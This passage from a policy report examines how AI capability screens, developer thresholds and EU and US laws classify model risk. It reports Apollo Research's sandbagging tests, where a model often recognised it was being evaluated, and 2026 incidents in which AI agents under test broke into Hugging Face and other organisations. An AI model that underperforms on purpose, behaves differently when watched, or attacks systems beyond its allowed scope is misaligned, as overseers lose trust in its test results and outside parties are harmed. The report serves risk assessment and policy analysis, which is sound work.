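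At the same price per token, a run ten times as long would cost $850, which many criminals could afford. Allowing more attempts also raises scores. GPT-5.5 solved 67% of AISI's expert tasks with one try at each, and about 90% with five.

Tools also improve after a test. AISI connects models to the network with fairly simple software, and says that better software or a person steering the model could produce stronger results. An attacker might have either. The model itself can also change. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, but the later version completed it in three of ten runs. A developer that had cleared the first version would have needed to test the second, although both had the same name.

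Developers train models to refuse requests for help with attacks, so a tester who has only the public version may record a refusal as a failure when the model could have succeeded. OpenAI gave government testers a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often. American testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation used it mainly when the ordinary version refused, and their experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI's testers saw GPT-5.5 complete an attack that GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed. The two teams set different tasks, so both may be right, but a developer that relied on only one team's results would have had a different picture of the model.

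Finally, most of the tests look only for risks that somebody has already defined. Yu and colleagues put 170 of the 210 sets of tests in this group, and classed only two as looking for entirely unforeseen risks. A model could pass all 170 and still have a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, looked for this by giving the model reasons to score badly. The results were reassuring at first sight. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but got 99.6% of the answers right.

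However, in 52% of the samples from that test, the model wrote something suggesting it recognised an evaluation, and in some it correctly named the kind of test. When Apollo ran the same questions without the incentive, none of the samples contained such remarks. Across Apollo's wider tests, 22% of the model's samples showed signs of this awareness, compared with 17% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 12% for an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex.

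A model might behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Apollo's results are therefore weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 doesn't hide its abilities than the 99.6% score suggests, though they don't show that it does. The problem is worse for a screen than for ordinary research, because a model that consistently held back would fail 59 runs as easily as ten and leave the testers confident in a false conclusion.

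### A laboratory trial of novices

Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. In late 2025, AISI concluded that some AI systems were bringing advanced laboratory skills within reach of laypeople (Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). The best direct evidence on that question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), is less alarming.

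Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work needed to build a virus from its genetic material. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

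Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, although that difference could also be due to chance.

Nine successes are too few to measure AI's effect on the whole workflow. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% range that runs from AI cutting the completion rate by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both ranges include a doubling, which is the warning level Anthropic uses in its own trials.

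To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. Adding runs is easy with simulated attacks, but here each extra run requires a person to spend weeks in a laboratory. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had already released stronger models.

The trial is still evidence against the most alarming view of the models available in mid-2025, that they would let most novices complete the work. Warnings based on written tests may therefore have been false alarms for those models, perhaps because such tests measure knowledge and a lack of practical skill held most novices back. But the trial doesn't rule out that those models could substantially help a few people, and it did not test later models.

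### How developers treat unclear results

Developers have mostly responded to unclear results by applying the stricter safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which brought tighter security for the model and stronger blocks on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for those measures, but said it could not clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

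OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI classed it as High for biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks, again as a precaution.

The second decision shows that precaution can put safeguards in place earlier than a trigger based on completed attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex never finished the 32-step attack, so it would not have met the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose. OpenAI had safeguards in place about two months before any model finished the attack. They may have been unnecessary for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they were ready when the company released GPT-5.5.

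To assess whether GPT-5.5 had reached the next threshold, Critical, OpenAI let the model search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, over several days. The model found promising leads and partly working attacks, but it did not independently build a complete one. OpenAI treated this as evidence that the model was High but not Critical. The company thought the main obstacle was the model's poor judgment about which leads to pursue.

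Less than four months later, in August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it confirmed the classification at the start of September. Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI had delayed public access and introduced new internal containment measures. Tests by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, supported the classification. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes several previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited but GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

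In this case the precaution was right, and OpenAI had stricter controls in place for more than three weeks before it had an answer. For Opus 4, the novice trial suggests that the precaution may have been unnecessary, but nobody can be sure. Both companies acted reasonably on what they knew, because the burden of the measures was small compared with the harm they might have prevented.

### What it takes to rule out a hazard

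The worst feature of an ordinary capability screen is that a developer gains by testing badly, because a weak test clears more models. A rule that treats a model as hazardous unless testers can show that it isn't corrects this. A weak test then leaves the model in the stricter class, so a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to fund a better test.

But under this rule, someone must still decide what counts as ruling a hazard out. No number of failures can show that a success rate is zero, so if developers applied the rule literally, they would put every model in the stricter class. In practice, people rule a hazard out when a model performs far below the threshold. Ten failures at a tenth of the budget were enough to convince most people about GPT-4o because it averaged fewer than two steps out of 32, but ten failures by a model that averages 16 steps should convince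 nobody.

A company can also choose when to be cautious. OpenAI counted GPT-5.5's failure to build a complete attack as evidence against the Critical class, but for GPT-6 Astra it asked whether it could rule that class out. The evidence about the two models differed, so both decisions may have been correct. But the Critical class burdens a developer much more than the High class does, because it can delay a release. Unless a company says beforehand what evidence would rule out each threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard to each model.

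Testers can set such a standard using the break-even calculation from the beginning of the report, in which safeguards were worth buying if the chance that the model was hazardous exceeded about 11%. Suppose testers start with even odds that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a model with that ability would succeed in 10% of runs. After ten failures, the chance that the new model has the ability is still 26%, so the safeguards should stay. After 21 failures, the chance drops just below 10%, and the developer could do without them.

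Now suppose also that, if the model has the ability, there is a one-in-five chance that the test can't reveal it, because the budget is too small or the model is performing below its ability. The chance that the model is hazardous then never falls below about 17%, however many runs the testers make. To clear the model, they need evidence about how well the test works. They could raise the budget tenfold, pay outside experts to improve the tools, or secretly train a model to hide a known ability and see whether the test finds it.

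These starting odds are guesses, but critics can change them and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do if a company says only that it has ruled something out. A developer could also publish a simpler version, such as requiring at least 59 runs at ten times the usual budget, with average progress below a stated level.

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and that the science of testing was not good enough to settle whether some models had crossed them. It gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing such tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials often left the question open, and they took so long that stronger models were available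 by the time they ended.

Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards in such cases and did not regret it, but it complained that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to act. A company can justify protecting its own model by saying that it can't rule out a danger, but a competitor that would have to adopt the same safeguards, or a government that would have to require them, is likely to ask for evidence that the danger exists.

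## Whether a screen for capabilities can classify deployments

A capability test gives the same result whether ten vetted researchers use a model or anyone can download it. To decide whether a particular release is hazardous, someone also has to look at who will use the model and for what.

### Why the release condition changes the class

The harm from a deployment depends on who has access, which safeguards are on, how many people use the model, which tools it can operate and what those tools control. Jackson and colleagues therefore want risk models to assess the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, instead of the model alone.

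Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the research arm of an AI developer, compares a model that searches a historical archive with a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. An error in the archive search wastes a reader's time, but an error in a patient's summary could hide an allergy. If one summary in 10,000 left out an allergy, a clinic that summarises 20 notes a day would get such an error about once every 500 days, while a national health service that summarises 200,000 a day would get 20 every day. If the software could also order drugs, doctors would have less chance to catch the mistake.

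A developer could allow for this with a screen that has two inputs, the model's capability class and the release condition. For example, the developer might let vetted security companies, but not the public, use a model that can complete the 32-step simulated attack. Testers would still not need to calculate a probability, but somebody would have to decide which combinations are acceptable.

### Harm under five release conditions

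Anterola and colleagues try to put numbers on these combinations for cyberattacks. They start from the $67.9 billion a year that they estimate public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add, then multiply the harm from each type of attacker by a figure for the release condition:

Multiplier = (access × capability × speed × evasion) + leakage

Access is the share of attackers who can get the model. Capability is how much of its ability they can use despite the safeguards. Speed is how heavily they can use the model, and evasion is the chance that monitoring misses them. Leakage covers other routes, such as theft.

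Anterola and colleagues assume that if a company sells only to vetted customers, about 1% of low-skilled criminals would get access, but nearly all state hackers would because they can pose as legitimate customers. Suppose the next three factors are 50%, 50% and 40% for both groups, and nothing leaks. The multiplier is then 0.001 for the criminals and about 0.1 for the state hackers, so the same identity checks work about 100 times better against the criminals than against the state hackers.

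The table gives the added harm per year for three estimates of what cybercrime costs without AI.

| Release condition | Multiplier | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
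| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

On the central baseline, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of its level under public access to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. The limit would be about 7.4% on the lowest baseline and 0.74% on the highest.

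Except for the multiplier for public access, which is 1 by definition, the multipliers are guesses, which Anterola and colleagues call "uncited author priors". To replace them, auditors would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often users get round a model's refusals, and how often criminals take over customers' accounts. If the true multipliers for vetted customers were a little over three times as high, vetted access would also add more than $1 billion on the central baseline. The authors therefore offer the 1.5% as a target for audits and don't claim that any company meets it.

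The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion in harm is the only one that holds for every baseline without relying on the guessed multipliers. Safety filters would be unlikely to change it. Even on the lowest baseline, they would have to prevent about 93% of the harm to bring it under $1 billion, and Anterola and colleagues assume they would prevent about 42%.

The zero for internal use is the hardest figure to believe. If thieves stole a model and posted it online, anyone could download it, which would add $135.8 billion a year in expected harm on the central baseline. A 0.74% annual chance of such a theft would add $1 billion a year, even if the company never released the model. A company that counts internal use as safe is assuming that its chance of such a theft is lower than 0.74% a year.

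### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The Act's rules for systems screen deployments without requiring anyone to estimate how likely harm is. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its provider intends it for a listed use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as examples.

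According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a provider must pass a conformity assessment, arrange for human oversight and keep extensive technical documentation before selling a high-risk system. These duties have not yet begun, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

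A system's class depends on what its provider says it is for. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026, under which officials would look at the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, it would count as high-risk. A provider could therefore avoid the stricter class by writing an exclusion into the instructions. Customers might ignore the exclusion, although in some cases the Act shifts the provider's duties to them.

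Article 6 also exempts some systems with a listed use if they have only a limited role in a decision, but it never exempts systems that profile people. Under the draft guidelines, software that points a recruiter to relevant information could be exempt because it only prepares the decision, whereas software that recommends a candidate could not.

The distinction between preparing a decision and making one is easier to write into a guideline than to apply in practice. If a recruiter has 200 applications and reads only the ten that the software lists first, the software has in effect rejected the other 190. The provider also makes the first judgment about whether its own system is exempt. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the legal scholar Ebers, who objects that the Act's categories are inflexible and that providers largely certify themselves.

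The list accounts for the setting in which a system is used, which capability tests ignore, but not for how often the system makes mistakes or how many people it affects. A recruitment tool for a firm with five employees can be in the same class as one that handles a million applicants. The list is also poorly suited to misuse because it relies on the purpose stated by the provider, which a criminal can ignore, for example by using a general coding assistant to break into a bank. Regulators therefore cannot use the list in place of a capability screen.

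### The case against compute thresholds

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the resulting duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. These duties already apply, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers. The Commission can also subject a model below the threshold to the same duties, using criteria that include its number of users.

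Cohere objects that compute is a poor guide to a model's capabilities, and that capabilities are a poor guide to risk. Developers can also make a model more capable with better training data or a better design. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Cohere compares the compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without asking whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a loose wire.

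Developers can also keep a capable model below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to do this, including reusing parts of existing models and letting a model do more computation when it answers. An ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that works through a problem repeatedly. The second model would be at a tenth of the EU's threshold, which does not count computation after training.

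*Thomson* (2026) describes further training of frontier models and puts the total for its larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold. Two stages account for 85% of that total, so it cannot include much of the computation used to train the original model. This kind of count measures the computation that the latest developer added, even though the model's abilities may come mostly from another developer's earlier training.

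Combined models cause a similar problem. Cohere points out that if one model writes a plan and another carries it out, adding their training compute could greatly overstate the risk, but counting each separately could miss what they do together.

### Compute as a first filter

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that compute is only an indirect sign of risk but defends its use as a threshold. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before there is a finished model to test, and they can rely on a measured number instead of an opinion. The threshold may also catch hazards that existing tests don't cover, since a model trained with unusually large amounts of compute may have abilities nobody has thought to check.

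This is a good reason to use compute to decide which models to examine first, but not to stop examining the others. A model below the threshold may never get the assessment that would show it was wrongly cleared, unless the Commission puts it in the stricter class for another reason. The compute figure is also less objective than it seems, because developers report it themselves and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical system for checking what they report.

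The experts in Schuett and colleagues' 2024 survey made a similar distinction. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.20 on the statement that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable, and 0.68 on using compute to pick out systems that need more scrutiny. On this second use, respondents from private companies averaged −0.17 and the others 0.79. Companies would have to pay for the extra scrutiny, so their opposition is weak evidence that compute doesn't work as a filter.

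### The tests in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

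New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its size tests and duties are similar to those in California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

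In both states, compute and revenue determine which companies have duties, and the definition of catastrophe determines which harms they must plan for. Each developer chooses how to assess the risk of a catastrophe and how much of it to accept, and doesn't have to show that the chance is below a stated limit. Two developers could therefore release equally dangerous models with very different safeguards and both comply.

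A revenue test reasonably spares small companies the cost of paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company with $50 million in revenue could let anyone download a highly capable model, while one with $600 million could offer a weaker model to a few customers. Only the second would have the main duties. Neither company's class depends on how many people can use its model or what they can do with it.

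### Models under test that reached outside systems

Rules that depend on release can treat an unreleased model as nearly harmless. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. *Beyond Training* warns that such exceptions for internal use further weaken the compute threshold. Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

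Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April.

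A capability screen would probably not have prevented these incidents, because the companies were running the tests to find out whether the models could hack. The mistake was to treat the tests as closed when the models could reach real systems. Testing can be more dangerous than public use, since testers may switch off safeguards, supply hacking tools, tell the model to attack something and run many copies at once.

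The incidents still don't show that internal use is as dangerous as public release. If each of the four break-ins had cost $4 million, the figure Anterola and colleagues use for a successful ransomware attack on a large company, the total would be $16 million. That is more than they allow for a year's internal use of one model, but less than 2% of $1 billion. Their formula would have excluded this harm because it counts only attacks by people who misuse a model, not attacks a model makes during a test.

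Developers could screen each test as they would a deployment, by asking whether the model can reach the internet, which safeguards are off, how many copies will run and who will monitor them. If a model with strong hacking skills had any route to the internet, an independent team would have to approve the test. A misconfigured test environment can look closed on paper, so someone would also have to try to get out of it before the model was put in.

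SB 53 goes further than the European rules by requiring large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around its controls, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. But it lets each company decide what counts as adequate isolation.

### Many deployments screened out as minor

Most screens consider one model, one system or one incident at a time. In the estimate by Anterola and colleagues, most of the harm comes from individually small attacks. They assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would lead to 16 million more phishing attempts a year, of which 12% would succeed and cost $10,000 each. The total is $19.2 billion a year, but each theft is far below the $1 billion in California's definition.

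A law that applies only to a single enormous incident would leave out such common crimes, which make up almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion. California's legislators may have meant to leave ordinary fraud to other laws, but regulators who applied only the catastrophe test would overlook the total.

Competition between developers can also hide the total. OpenAI considers a model's "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models to the public. If one withdrew its model, criminals could switch to another, so each company could truthfully report that its own model added almost nothing, even if the ten together added the full $67.9 billion a year.

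Adding up ten separate estimates would also be wrong. If each company compared its model with a world that had no AI, the ten estimates would total $679 billion, ten times too much. European regulators can add the shares of different chemicals on a site because each tonne adds to the stock, but AI models can replace one another. A regulator would need to compare the estimated cost of cybercrime with none of the ten models available to the cost with all of them available.

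Deployments can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies let the same model approve payments, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance a year of an error that costs it $2 million. Each company faces an expected loss of only $2,000 a year and might reasonably treat the system as minor. If the errors are independent, about one company a year will lose $2 million. But if the errors come from a faulty update that reaches every customer at once, there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the companies together lose $2 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, and a company that examined only its own system could not see the difference.

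Nuclear engineers look for this kind of problem by assuming higher failure rates for all low-rated parts at once. An AI regulator could do something similar by assuming that a widely used model fails for all its customers on the same day, then working out which services would stop. It could judge whether the damage would be tolerable even if it didn't know how likely the failure was.

Some regulators would first need to know who uses which systems. In the public consultation that accompanied the expert survey, 14 of the 45 participants suggested thresholds based on the setting or the number of users. Providers can easily count users, and a threshold based on that number would identify a weak but widely used system that a capability screen would clear. The number would have to be combined with information about what the system is used for, because a spelling checker with 100 million users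 is still mostly harmless.

Europe has some of the data such a count would require. Providers that claim an exemption under Article 6 must register the system, so officials could see how many systems have left the high-risk class. To add up the risk, they would also need to know how many people each system affects and which systems run on the same model. But Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus has reduced the information providers must register.
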